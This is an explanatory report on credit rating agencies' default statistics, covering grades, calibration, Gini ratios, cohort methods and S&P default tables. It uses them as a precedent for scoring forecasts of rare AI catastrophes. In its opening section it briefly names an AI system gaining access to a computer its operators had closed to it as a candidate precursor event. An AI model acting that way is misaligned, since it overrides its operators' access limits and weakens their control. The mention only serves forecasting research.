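# Credit rating agencies' default statistics as a precedent for scoring forecasts of rare AI catastrophes

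## What ratings predict, and why rare events are hard to score

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts in full and on time. The three main agencies, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch Ratings, also publish statistics on how often the borrowers in each grade later failed to pay. *Form NRSRO*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's registration form, now requires registered agencies to publish these statistics. Borrowers in the upper grades seldom fail to pay, so the statistics are probably the longest public record of anyone grading the likelihood of rare events in advance and then counting the outcomes.

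Nobody can wait for an AI catastrophe to learn whether a developer's forecast of it was sound. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead score developers on precursor events, which are smaller, more frequent events that seem to lie on the path to a catastrophe and whose occurrence outsiders can check. An AI system gaining access to a computer that its operators had closed to it would be a candidate. The rating agencies' history offers mixed evidence on whether a good forecasting record on small events justifies trust in a forecast of the large one. For decades, most of the companies that defaulted had ratings at the bottom of the scale, yet in 2007–2009 securities built from US mortgages failed at many times the rates that the agencies had assumed.

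### Bonds, defaults and letter grades

A bond is a loan that investors make directly to a company or a government. The borrower, called the issuer, promises to pay interest and to return the sum lent, called the principal. A default is a failure to pay as promised, which includes more than bankruptcy. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) counted 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024. Nearly 60% of them were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gives its creditors something worth less than the original promise. Rating agencies have to decide what counts as a default, and under Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024), it typically has to involve money owed to an unaffiliated, outside investor.

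A credit rating is a letter grade that summarizes an agency's view of an issuer or a particular debt. The descriptions below follow S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024).

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Capacity to pay, as S&P describes it |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong |
| AA | Aa | Very strong |
| A | A | Strong, somewhat exposed to bad economic conditions |
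| BBB | Baa | Adequate, more exposed to bad economic conditions |
| BB | Ba | Faces major ongoing uncertainties |
| B | B | Sufficient now, vulnerable to bad conditions |
| CCC and below | Caa and below | Dependent on favourable conditions, or close to default |

Plus and minus signs (at Moody's, the numbers 1 to 3) divide most grades further. Investors call ratings of BBB- or higher investment grade and lower ratings speculative grade.

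Agencies earn their fees in one of two ways. Under the issuer-pay model, the borrower pays for its own rating, and the agency can publish it for free. Under the subscription model, investors pay, and only they see the ratings. Either payer may have an interest in the rating. Issuers clearly do, since a higher rating usually means a lower interest rate. S&P Global Ratings says it keeps the staff who negotiate fees off the committees that vote on ratings.

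All three agencies say that a rating does not stand for a specific probability of default. S&P Global Ratings (2009, republished 2018) describes its ratings as primarily relative rankings and "not measures of absolute default probability". Fitch Ratings adds that this holds even though it publishes default histories, because those cover past performance and future performance could differ materially. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) calls the agency's ratings ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the size of the gaps between ratings. Moody's also takes into account how much investors would expect to lose in a default, so two bonds with the same chance of default can receive different ratings if one would repay more afterwards.

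### Ranking and calibration

Rank-ordering measures how well ratings place the borrowers that default below those that do not. Calibration measures how closely forecast probabilities match the frequencies later observed. A forecaster can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated.

Suppose an agency sorts 2,000 companies into two groups of 1,000 and expects 1% of the upper group and 5% of the lower to default within a year. Instead, 40 companies in the upper group (4%) and 200 in the lower (20%) default. The agency ranked the groups correctly and was right that the lower group would default five times as often, but both default rates were four times what it had predicted. The grades would have been useful to an investor who only wanted to know which group was safer, but a bank that had set aside money for defaults of 1% and 5% would have run out.

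The Gini ratio, the usual measure of rank-ordering, does not detect that kind of error, because multiplying every forecast by four leaves it unchanged. The ratio is 100% if every defaulter was rated below every survivor and zero if the ratings did no better than chance. For US companies since 1981, S&P Global Ratings puts the long-run average one-year ratio at 80.7%, which is high.

In real default data too, the ranking of grades can hold while the default rates change. S&P Global Ratings' yearly tables show that 16.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 1991 and none did in 2007. For companies rated B-, one notch lower, the figures were 32.43% and 0.88%. The lower grade had the higher default rate in both years, even though both rates fell sharply. S&P concludes that readers misuse its averages when they treat them as the probability that a given borrower will default. It judges its own performance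 chiefly by how well its ratings rank borrowers by risk, and secondarily by absolute default rates.

Moody's offers a practical defence of the same choice. If each letter had to match a fixed default rate, the agency would need to downgrade borrowers in bulk before every downturn and then reverse most of the changes soon after. Ratings would be far more volatile and, Moody's believes, would hardly improve predictions over the medium and long term. Letting each grade's default rate vary is reasonable for someone choosing between two company bonds, but the main performance measure then does not detect an error in the level of default risk if all grades share it.

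### Pools, layers and the numbers behind the letters

The level matters much more when the rated debt is a claim on many loans. An asset-backed security (ABS) pays its investors from a pool of loans, such as mortgages or car loans. The arranger sets up a separate legal entity, which buys the loans with the money investors pay for the securities. The securities usually come in tranches, which are layers of the pool's payments that absorb losses in a fixed order.

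Suppose an arranger pools 100 loans of $1,000 each and sells the pool in three layers. For simplicity, assume that a loan in default returns nothing. The equity layer of $5,000 takes the first losses, the mezzanine layer of $15,000 takes the next, and the senior layer of $80,000 loses money only if total losses exceed $20,000.

| Loans that default | Loss to equity | Loss to mezzanine | Loss to senior |
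|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | none | none |
| 12 | $5,000 | $7,000 | none |
| 25 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

The senior investors need to know the chance that more than 20 of the 100 loans fail, and care little about whether any particular loan does. The chance that a particular loan fails is an individual forecast, the probability of one event taken alone. The investors need a joint forecast, the probability of several events happening together, which depends on both the average default rate and how much defaults tend to cluster.

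A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a tranched security whose pool consists of bonds, loans or tranches of other securities. An arranger could gather the mezzanine layers of fifty pools like the one above and divide their payments into three layers again. The senior investors in this CDO would lose money only if many of the fifty mezzanine layers failed at the same time.

To rate such a layer with a model, an agency needs default rates as inputs, so here the agencies did attach numbers to their letter grades. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), a history based largely on interviews with people in these markets, describes how the agencies derived default rates for each grade from their records of company defaults. In the early 1990s, Moody's estimated that 1.0% of companies rated Aaa and 4.4% of those rated Baa would default within ten years.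 S&P's CDO model also assumed a default rate for each grade. GlobalCapital's *S&P's New CDO Rating Model* reports that a revision lowered the assumed rates for assets rated A and above and left those for BBB through B unchanged.

Moody's has disclosed that it built its table of "idealized" default rates in 1989, using company defaults from 1970 to 1989. For four middle and lower grades (A2, Baa2, Ba2 and B2), it set the ten-year rate equal to the historical one. For Aaa and Aa2, where defaults are rarest and the data thinnest, it deliberately set the rate below the historical one. It filled in all other grades and periods by interpolation. As of November 2023, it had never published a revision.

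The agencies' denial that a rating is a probability forecast is mostly believable for a company, because analysts study the business, a committee votes on a letter, and nobody has to write down a probability. It is harder to accept for a tranche, because Moody's uses its table both to suggest default and loss rates for the assets in the pool and to match the modelled loss on the tranche to a letter. Moody's answers that the table is "highly stylized", that other assumptions also shape the result, and that it measures the performance of ratings in other ways. That is a fair account of the table's purpose, but if the default and loss rates used for the pool are much too low, the tranche ratings will still be too high. Griffin and Tang, in their study of how an agency rated CDOs, took the default probability standards seriously enough to check whether the agency applied them consistently.

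S&P Global Ratings' definitions also make claims about levels of creditworthiness, beyond ranking debts. S&P associates its highest grades with the ability to survive extreme economic stress without default. It also wants each letter to mean roughly the same creditworthiness for a Canadian mining company, a Wisconsin school district and a British mortgage-backed security, although it expects to be able to test this only over several economic cycles. The results so far are poor. According to S&P Global's records through 2024, 0.34% of AAA companies and 3.49% of AAA structured securities (the family that includes ABS and CDOs) have defaulted within five years. Within each family, lower grades have generally defaulted more often, as they should. Moody's now adds the suffix "(sf)" to structured ratings so that nobody assumes the same letter will behave alike in both families.

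Many users, meanwhile, needed to know the absolute level of default risk and treated the letter grades as a measure of it. MacKenzie cites a 2007 count of more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated ratings, and a survey in which 74% of US fund managers were bound by a minimum grade for at least some of what they bought. Such rules make little sense if the grades only rank risk. People in the market also often took AAA to mean practically free of default risk. It therefore seems right to test company ratings mainly on ranking, and structured ratings on calibration as well. A developer that states a probability of catastrophe explicitly claims a level of risk, which a ranking test could not check.

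### Scoring a forecast of something that rarely happens

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. The best-known one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a default a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not.

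The rule is proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score, in this case the lowest. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting either zero or 20% raises it to 0.10. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero only when f equals p.

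For rare events, though, reporting an honest probability instead of zero barely improves a forecaster's expected Brier score. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, reporting zero worsens the expected score by 0.001², or one millionth. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe this year at zero, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If no catastrophe occurs, they score 0, 0.000001 and 0.0001, and the forecaster who ruled it out comes first because lower scores are better. If 1 in 1,000 is correct, this happens in 999 years out of 1,000 on average.

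The problem is the limited evidence more than the scoring formula. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.999 under the 1-in-1,000 forecast and 0.99 under the 1-in-100 forecast, so observing one favours the 1-in-1,000 forecast by a factor of only 1.009. It would take about 300 independent years without a catastrophe to reject the 1-in-100 forecast at the usual 5% level, and about 3,000 to reject the 1-in-1,000 forecast. Other proper scoring rules penalise a forecast of zero more heavily if a catastrophe occurs (the logarithmic score does so without limit), but they cannot make a year without a catastrophe more informative. A catastrophe would be informative, since it is ten times as likely under the 1-in-100 forecast as under the 1-in-1,000 forecast, but it still would not refute the 1-in-1,000 forecast and would come too late to be useful.

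Rating agencies can test forecasts of rare defaults because they rate many companies. If 5,000 companies each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of default every year, then twenty years give 100,000 company-years and about 100 defaults. At 1 in 100 there would be about 1,000, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. Even so, defaults among the highest-rated companies are too rare to measure this way. In S&P Global Ratings' table for 1981–2008, the one-year default rate of AAA companies is zero in all 28 years, which fits a true rate of 1 in 10,000 about as well as a true rate of zero.

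Precursor events would give AI forecasters some of the volume that rating agencies get from rating many borrowers. If a developer gave each of 200 such events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. If 60 happened, that would count heavily against the developer's forecasts, provided the events did not share a cause. But deriving a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from these forecasts requires a further assumption about how the smaller events combine to produce one, and scoring the forecasts would not test that assumption.

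## How default statistics became a public record, to June 2007

### Hickman's count of bond defaults

An early large comparison of ratings with defaults came from outside the agencies. The introduction to W. Braddock Hickman's *Corporate Bond Quality and Investor Experience* (1958) describes a study of bonds with a face value of $71.5 billion that US railroads, utilities and industrial companies sold between 1900 and 1943. According to *Ratings Versus Spreads as Indicators of Price Risk* (2019), Hickman had helped direct an earlier study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, and later became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

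The ratings came from four agencies: Moody's, Fitch, and the two firms that merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's. Their ratings were similar enough for Hickman to combine them into a median. The table gives the share of large bond issues, measured by face value, that defaulted at any time before the debt ended.

| Median agency rating when sold | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|
| Grade 1 (Aaa at Moody's) | 5.9% |
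| Grade 2 (Aa) | 6.0% |
| Grade 3 | 13.4% |
| Grade 4 | 19.1% |
| Grades 5 to 9 | 42.4% |
| No rating | 28.6% |

Lower-rated debt defaulted more often, although the top two grades had nearly the same default rate. Nearly 6% of the best-rated debt defaulted, in a period that included the Great Depression.

The agencies did worse at comparing industries. They had favoured the railroads, yet 28.1% of railroad debt defaulted, against 14.8% for industrial companies and 10.6% for utilities. Hickman found the rankings quite accurate within one industry over the same years. The main errors came from misjudging the earnings trends of whole industries and not allowing fully for the business cycle. Industry trends and the business cycle affect many borrowers at once, so an agency could misjudge both and still rank companies well within each industry.

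Default rates depended heavily on when a bond was outstanding. Of the debt that companies sold before 1932 and that ended in 1932–1943, 23% defaulted, compared with 4% of the debt that they both sold and retired in 1932–1943. Because an average over the whole period mixed such different conditions, Hickman also divided the period into eleven four-year intervals, sorted the bonds by their rating at the start of each interval, and counted those that defaulted by its end. This is close to the cohort method that agencies use today.

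Hickman also tested a market measure of risk, the extra yield that investors demand on a bond compared with the safest bonds of the same maturity. Over four-year periods, high-grade lists chosen by this measure usually had fewer defaults than lists of equal size chosen by agency rating. However, grades based on this measure were much less stable than agency ratings, and a fixed yield threshold classed too many bonds as high-grade in optimistic years.

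The study left out financial companies' bonds and real estate mortgage bonds. Most of the mortgage bonds were claims on office buildings and homes, so the study provides no evidence on how well agencies rated debt that depended on property.

### Altman's bond mortality

Hickman's best-known result was that investors had earned 8.6% a year on bonds in grades 5 to 9 and 5.1% on those in grade 1, even after defaults. Hickman warned that this held only for broad holdings over long periods. According to Financial History (2022), Wall Street nevertheless took the result to mean that speculative-grade bonds offered free money, and used it to promote the new market for them.

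As that market grew, the usual measure of defaults became misleading. Analysts divided the debt that defaulted in a year by all the debt outstanding. If $0.5 billion of a $10 billion market defaults every year, the rate is 5%. If companies then sell another $10 billion of bonds, few of which default in their first year, the rate falls to about 2.5%, even though the old bonds are no safer.

Altman (1989), in *Measuring Corporate Bond Mortality and Performance*, borrowed a solution from life insurance. Actuaries do not divide all deaths by the whole population, because a country with many young people would then look healthy whatever happened to its old people. They ask what share of the people who reach a given age die before their next birthday. Edward Altman, a finance professor, asked the same of bonds, grouping them by original rating and by years since issue. If m₁ is the share of debt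 that defaults in its first year, m₂ the share of the surviving debt that defaults in its second, and so on, then:

Cumulative mortality after T years = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − m_T)

Altman found that bonds in every rating grade had returned more than US Treasury bonds over ten years. Bonds rated B and CCC had the highest returns in the first four years after issue, even though they defaulted relatively often.

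The estimates were unstable. Altman's *Defaults and Returns on High-Yield Bonds Through the First Half of 1991* reports that the five-year mortality of B-rated bonds rose from 11.56% to 20.87% between 1989 and 1990, so one bad year nearly doubled a figure based on many years of data. The choice of denominator also mattered. In the same article, the conventional default rate for the first half of 1991 was 5.48%, but it rose to 6.26% once Altman removed debt that had already defaulted and so could not default again. The two figures imply that about an eighth of the debt in the original denominator was already in default.

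### Why the agencies published their own

The agencies began counting defaults around this time. By 1989, when it built its table of idealized default rates, Moody's had compiled company defaults back to 1970. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were both publishing default studies by early 1998 at the latest. *Default Rates*, a web page of credit data, cites a January 1998 Standard & Poor's article on global defaults and a February 1998 Moody's study covering 1920–1997.

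No US law yet required the agencies to publish default statistics, and their most likely motive was reputation. Many laws and regulations gave special treatment to debt rated by a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). Under the old system, SEC staff granted that status by letter, chiefly to agencies whose ratings the main users across the country considered credible and reliable (SEC 2007). Statistics that showed lower-rated debt defaulting more often were good evidence of reliability. Academics were also publishing default rates by rating, so the subject would have been public anyway, and an agency that published its own statistics could at least choose the method.

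### Following a cohort

A cohort is all ratings outstanding on a start date, followed for a fixed number of years. S&P Global calls cohorts "static pools". It forms a new one every January and explains its calculations in an appendix to its yearly default study. The invented example below follows the same steps.

Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies on 1 January, with 500 at A, 300 at BB and 200 at B. On 31 December it checks each company again and records the results in a transition matrix, which shows the share of companies in each grade that kept their rating, moved to another grade, defaulted or were no longer rated.

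| Rating on 1 January | A | BB | B | Default | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 companies) | 92% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| BB (300) | 5% | 78% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| B (200) | 0% | 5% | 78% | 5% | 12% |

Each row adds up to 100%. Of the 300 companies that began at BB, 24 ended the year at B and three defaulted. The matrix compares only two dates, so a company that fell from A to BB in May and returned to A in October counts as unchanged.

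The agency then keeps following the same 1,000 companies. It counts every default against the rating that the company had on the start date.

| Rating at the start | Defaults within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 companies) | 0 (0%) | 2 (0.4%) | 10 (2%) |
| BB (300) | 3 (1%) | 18 (6%) | 45 (15%) |
| B (200) | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |

The percentages are cumulative default rates. The long periods are the harder test of the original rating. If an agency rates a company A, cuts it to B in the fifth year and the company defaults in the sixth, the default still counts against A in the cohort's ten-year figure. In the one-year statistics it counts against B, where a default is less surprising.

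For one cohort, calculating the cumulative default rate takes a single division. Averaging many cohorts is harder, because an old cohort may have fifteen years of results and the newest only one. S&P Global averages the default rate for each year after the start date separately, counting only companies that have not yet defaulted, and multiplies the survival rates together as Altman did. If ten of the 200 B companies default in each of the first three years, the yearly rates are 10/200, 10/190 and 10/180, or 5.0%, 5.3% and 5.6%. The share that survives is 0.950 × 0.947 × 0.944 = 0.85, so the cumulative default rate is again 15%. In S&P Global's own data, yearly rates of 3.5%, 3.4% and 3.0% for speculative-grade companies combine into a three-year rate of 9.5%.

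One default can enter the averages several times. S&P Global gives the example of a company that is rated BB in mid-1986, drops to B in 1988, loses its rating in 1990 and defaults in 1993. The company is in the 1987 and 1988 cohorts as a BB and in the 1989 and 1990 cohorts as a B. Its default counts in all four, in their fourth to seventh years. Because the 44 yearly cohorts share defaults in this way, they are far from independent tests.

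### Withdrawn ratings and the meaning of default

An agency may stop rating a company because the company has repaid its debt or merged with another, which is usually harmless. It may also stop because the company is in trouble and refuses to give it information. Of the 23,831 companies in S&P Global's study of 1981–2024, 13,432 had lost their rating without defaulting first, and 3,556 had defaulted.

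In a variation on the earlier example of 200 companies rated B, the agency withdraws 60 of their ratings within three years, 24 in the first year and 18 in each of the next two. Of the 30 defaults, 24 happen while the company still has a rating and six happen after the agency has withdrawn it, two in the second year and four in the third. The agency could report any of four default rates.

| Treatment of withdrawn ratings | Calculation | Three-year default rate |
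|---|---|---|
| Keep following the companies | 30 of 200 | 15.0% |
| Stop following them but leave them in the total | 24 of 200 | 12.0% |
| Remove them from the year after withdrawal | 1 − (190/200 × 158/166 × 134/140) | 13.5% |
| Leave them out altogether | 24 of 140 | 17.1% |

S&P Global uses the first treatment. It tries to keep track of companies after withdrawing their ratings, and counts later defaults in the cohorts the companies belonged to. This seems the best choice for an investor who buys a bond and keeps it, since the bond can still default after the agency stops rating it, but it works only if the agency finds out about those defaults.

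The definition of default can change the result even more. S&P Global dates a default from the earliest of a missed payment, a bankruptcy filing, the announcement of a distressed exchange, or its own decision to lower the rating to a default grade. It normally allows five business days for a late payment. If the contract sets a grace period, it instead allows that period or 30 days, whichever is shorter. A company is in default even if it fails to pay on only one class of debt, but a missed dividend on preferred stock does not count. If 12 of the 30 defaults in the example were distressed exchanges, an agency that counted only missed payments and bankruptcies would report 18 of 200, or 9%.

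Default statistics also differ in how they weight defaults. Hickman weighted bonds by face value, while S&P Global counts each company once. The investment bank Lehman Brothers was one of 127 defaulters in 2008 but accounted for about a third of the debt affected. Counting companies is the better test of an agency's judgement because it gives each rating decision equal weight, but it doesn't show how much money investors had at stake.

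S&P Global recalculates its whole default history every year, correcting errors and sometimes changing which companies it includes. Each study replaces the one before it. The newest figures are probably the most accurate, but a reader who wants to see the record as investors saw it in 2006 needs the studies that existed then.

### Calculating a Gini ratio

The three-year results above are enough to calculate the Gini ratio, which measures rank-ordering. Fifty of the 1,000 companies defaulted. The calculation starts with the lowest grade and works upwards, with running totals of companies and defaults.

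| Grades included so far | Share of all companies | Share of all defaults |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 60% |
| B and BB | 50% | 96% |
| B, BB and A | 100% | 100% |

A graph can show how well ratings rank companies by plotting the share of companies, starting with the lowest-rated, against their share of defaults, and joining the points with straight lines from the origin. If the ratings carried no information, the lowest-rated 20% of companies would have 20% of the defaults, and the line would be the diagonal. The better the ranking, the further the line rises above the diagonal.

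The area under the line in the example has three pieces:

(0.2 × 0.6)/2 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.96)/2 + 0.5 × (0.96 + 1)/2 = 0.784

Subtracting the 0.5 that lies under the diagonal leaves 0.284. With a perfect ranking, the 50 defaulters would be the 50 lowest-rated companies, so the line would reach 100% of defaults after only 5% of companies. The area under that line is 0.975, or 0.475 above the diagonal. The Gini ratio is the actual area divided by the perfect one:

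0.284 / 0.475 = 0.60, or 60%

With only three grades, this agency could not have reached a ratio of 100%. Even if all 50 defaulters had come from grade B, the ratio would have been 84%, because they would have shared that grade with 150 companies that did not default. Finer grades make a higher ratio possible, so comparing the ratios of two agencies with different scales can mislead.

The ratio can even rise when default rates turn out far worse than expected. If four times as many companies default in every grade, making 8, 72 and 120, each grade still has the same share of all defaults, so the line does not move. But with 200 defaults, a perfect ranking would need 20% of companies to reach all of them, so its area above the diagonal shrinks to 0.4. The ratio rises to 0.284/0.4, or 71%, even though 60% of B companies have defaulted. In practice, though, S&P Global finds that the ratio tends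 to fall when defaults are high, because more of the better-rated companies deteriorate quickly in a downturn.

### The 2006 Act and Exhibit 1

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, which became law on 29 September 2006, made performance statistics a condition of official status. It replaced the SEC's staff letters with formal registration and was meant to improve ratings through accountability, transparency and competition. There was little competition at the time. According to a Senate report that the SEC cites, the two largest agencies had about 80% of the market by revenue and rated more than 99% of publicly traded debt and preferred stock.

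The SEC proposed its rules in February 2007 and published the final version on 18 June. Form NRSRO took effect that day, and most of the other rules on 26 June, the deadline in the Act. An agency that did not already have a staff letter generally also had to submit statements from at least ten large investors saying that they had seriously considered its ratings for three years.

An agency reported its performance statistics in Exhibit 1 of the form. The SEC (2007) asked for figures over short, medium and long periods up to the latest year-end, including, where applicable, historical downgrade and default rates for each rating category and notch. The agency also had to define its ratings and explain the inputs, time horizons and measures it used. Once registered, it had to update the exhibit within 90 days of the end of each year and make it public, on its website or by comparable means.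 The SEC tightened the publication requirement in later versions of the form, and the current version requires free access on the agency's website.

The Act did not define the statistics, and the SEC left most of the choices to the agencies. The SEC had asked whether to standardise the statistics. Three respondents favoured this because it would make agencies easier to compare. Others replied that agencies used different rating methods and definitions of default, and that common measures might interfere with how they set ratings. The SEC decided it was "not prepared to prescribe standard metrics at this time".

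This was a serious weakness, because a reader comparing two agencies would have struggled to tell better ratings from a calculation that made the ratings look better. In the invented cohort, an agency could have reported a three-year default rate for its B companies of 9%, 12%, 13.5%, 15% or 17.1%, and any of these would have satisfied Exhibit 1 as long as the agency explained its method. The objection about rating methods is weak, since a regulator can fix how agencies count outcomes without telling them how to choose ratings. The agencies' different definitions of default were a real obstacle, but they were also the best reason to adopt a common definition.

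Exhibit 1 set no minimum standard of accuracy either, and its instructions did not expressly require separate figures for asset-backed securities and companies. The SEC had also raised the possibility of checking ratings against market prices, much as Hickman had done with yields, but put the idea off for further study. It changed the disclosure rules in 2009 and 2014.

The new system took effect too late for anyone to use it as a warning about mortgages. On 10 July 2007, 22 days after the form took effect, Moody's downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. An agency did not have to publish its exhibit until ten business days after the SEC approved its registration, and even an exhibit published in June would have covered results only through 2006.

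## How company ratings performed, 1981–2025

### Default rates by grade

Company defaults have been falling since 2023. They fell by 19% worldwide in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. S&P Global Ratings' *Credit Market Ratings Performance Research* (2026) reports 91 defaults by early November 2026, compared with 100 by the same point in 2025. The table gives S&P Global Ratings' average default rates by grade for 1981–2024.

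| Grade at the start | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Default rates rise with every step down the scale except the first, from AAA to AA. Over five and ten years, AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies. This exception means little because so few companies are rated AAA (seven in January 2024) that one or two defaults can reverse the order. Only eight companies that started at AAA have defaulted, including General Motors and Eastman Kodak, on average 18 years later.

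The relative differences in default rates between grades narrow over longer periods. CCC/C companies were nine times as likely as B companies to default within a year, but only 2.3 times as likely to default within ten. About half of the CCC/C defaults within ten years came in the first year, compared with a twentieth for BBB companies. A CCC/C rating therefore mainly indicates near-term risk, and one year of results provides little test of a BBB rating.

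Over ten years, speculative-grade companies defaulted 11 times as often as investment-grade ones. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, reports a ratio of nearly 18 for its own ratings in 2011–2025. Its figure combines all the sectors it rates and starts after the financial crisis, so the higher ratio doesn't show that KBRA judges companies better. For companies S&P rated in January 2011, the ten-year ratio was 32.

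### How well the grades ranked companies

The worldwide one-year Gini ratio has averaged 82.9%. It was 90.2% in 2023 and 89.4% in 2024. In the one-year data, speculative-grade companies made up 41.2% of the ratings but 96.9% of the defaults.

In S&P's yearly tables, a higher grade rarely had a higher default rate than the grade below it. Over 44 years, B companies had a higher default rate than BB companies in every year except 1982, and CCC/C companies had a higher rate than B companies in every year except 1981. S&P rated fewer than 350 speculative-grade companies in total in each of those two years. BB companies defaulted more often than BBB companies in 36 years, and neither grade had any defaults in five. In the other three years, the BBB default rate was higher, by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

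The ranking was less dependable for banks, insurers and other financial companies. Their average Gini ratio over one year was 80.4%, almost the same as for other companies, but over seven years it was 59.7%, against 66.0% for the others. Seven years before default, the median financial defaulter had an investment-grade rating of BBB-, while the median non-financial defaulter was rated B+. The one-year ratio for financial companies also varied much more from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for other companies. Some of that variation is noise, because only 339 financial companies defaulted in 44 years, compared with 3,217 others.

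### 2008 and 2009

The financial crisis was a severe test of both the ranking and the level of default risk.

| Grade on 1 January | Average, 1981–2024 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.00% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.22% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.55% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.20% | 0.82% | 0.76% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 4.09% | 10.87% |
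| CCC/C | 26.12% | 15.24% | 27.27% | 49.46% |

The broad grades kept their order in both years. B companies defaulted far more often than BB companies, and CCC/C companies far more often than B companies. The ranking was much weaker near the top of the scale. In 2008, AA and A companies had the same default rate, and when the grades are split into notches, AA companies defaulted more often (0.43%) than BBB+ companies (0.19%). Only 14 investment-grade companies defaulted that year, too few to compare neighbouring notches reliably. However, they made up 14% of the year's defaults among companies with a rating on 1 January, compared with the usual 3%.

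Lehman Brothers was the largest of them, with debts of $144 billion. S&P still rated it A when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, so investors who relied on the rating had almost no warning.

The default rate within each grade was unstable. The default rate of B companies in 2009 was nearly four times its long-run average and more than 40 times its 2007 rate. S&P responded to the crisis by downgrading 16% of companies in 2008 and 19% in 2009, against an average of 11%. This moved many weakening companies into lower grades, but too few, or too late, to keep each grade's default rate steady.

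Measured over five-year periods, company ratings performed worse around the 2001 wave of defaults than in the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Of the investment-grade companies in the January 1998 cohort, 2.38% defaulted within five years, compared with 1.19% of the January 2007 cohort. Among speculative-grade companies, 29.8% of the 1999 cohort defaulted within five years, compared with 14.5% of the 2007 cohort. Overall, it is fair to say that company ratings held up in the crisis as a ranking of risk, except in the upper grades in 2008.

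### One grade, many default rates

A grade's default rate can change so much that a low grade in one year is safer than a higher grade in another. In 2007, 0.25% of B companies defaulted, about a quarter of the 0.99% rate for BBB companies in 2002, although BBB is two full grades higher. The long-run average for B companies was 2.93%, about twelve times their 2007 rate.

Longer periods smooth these swings less than one might expect, because some five-year periods include a severe downturn and others don't. Within five years, 6.9% of the speculative-grade companies in the 2004 cohort defaulted, compared with 29.8% in the 1999 cohort. The investment-grade rate varied even more in relative terms, from 0.09% for the 2010 cohort to 2.38% for the 1998 cohort.

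Defaults by investment-grade companies may also have undergone a lasting decline. They averaged 2.9 a year in 1981–2010, but only seven have occurred since, about one every two years, even though S&P now rates far more of these companies than it did in the 1980s. Two of the seven were Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company, which failed together in March 2023. It is hard to tell whether S&P has become better at grading investment-grade companies or whether conditions since 2010 have been easier for them. Either way, the long-run average is a doubtful guide to such a company's risk today.

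### Late downgrades

One-year figures count a default against the company's grade on 1 January, so if the company was downgraded late in the previous year, the default doesn't count against the higher grade. Such downgrades are common because most companies decline slowly at first and then quickly. Across all defaulters since 1981, the median rating was B+ seven years before default, B- nine months before, and CCC only about a month before. Companies that defaulted in 2022–2024 reached the lowest grades earlier, with a median of CCC+ about a year before default, which probably helps explain the high recent Gini ratios.

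Of the companies that defaulted in 2024, 130 had a rating at the start of the year, and 97 of those were already rated CCC/C. The mix of grades is different over longer periods. Each column in the table below covers a period ending in December 2024 and shows the grades that defaulters had when it began.

| Grade on the start date | From January 2024 (130 defaults) | From January 2022 (273) | From January 2020 (426) |
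|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| BB | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| B | 23% | 51% | 52% |
| CCC/C | 75% | 41% | 35% |

Most of the companies that defaulted within five years were rated B at the start, though about nine in ten B-rated companies did not default. Very few of the defaulters started at BBB and none started higher, so the ratings had separated the safest companies from the rest well in advance.

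A defaulter's rating can depend heavily on the date used. Samhällsbyggnadsbolaget, a Swedish property company, was rated BBB-, which is investment grade, a year before it defaulted in March 2024. By January 2024, S&P had cut it to speculative grade, so it counts as a speculative-grade default in the one-year figures. Atos, a French technology company, was rated BBB+ three years before it missed an interest payment in July 2024, and BB one year before. About 11% of all defaulters since 1981 were investment grade when S&P first rated them. Among those still rated at the start of the year in which they defaulted, 3% were investment grade. At the moment of default, the share was just over 0.5%.

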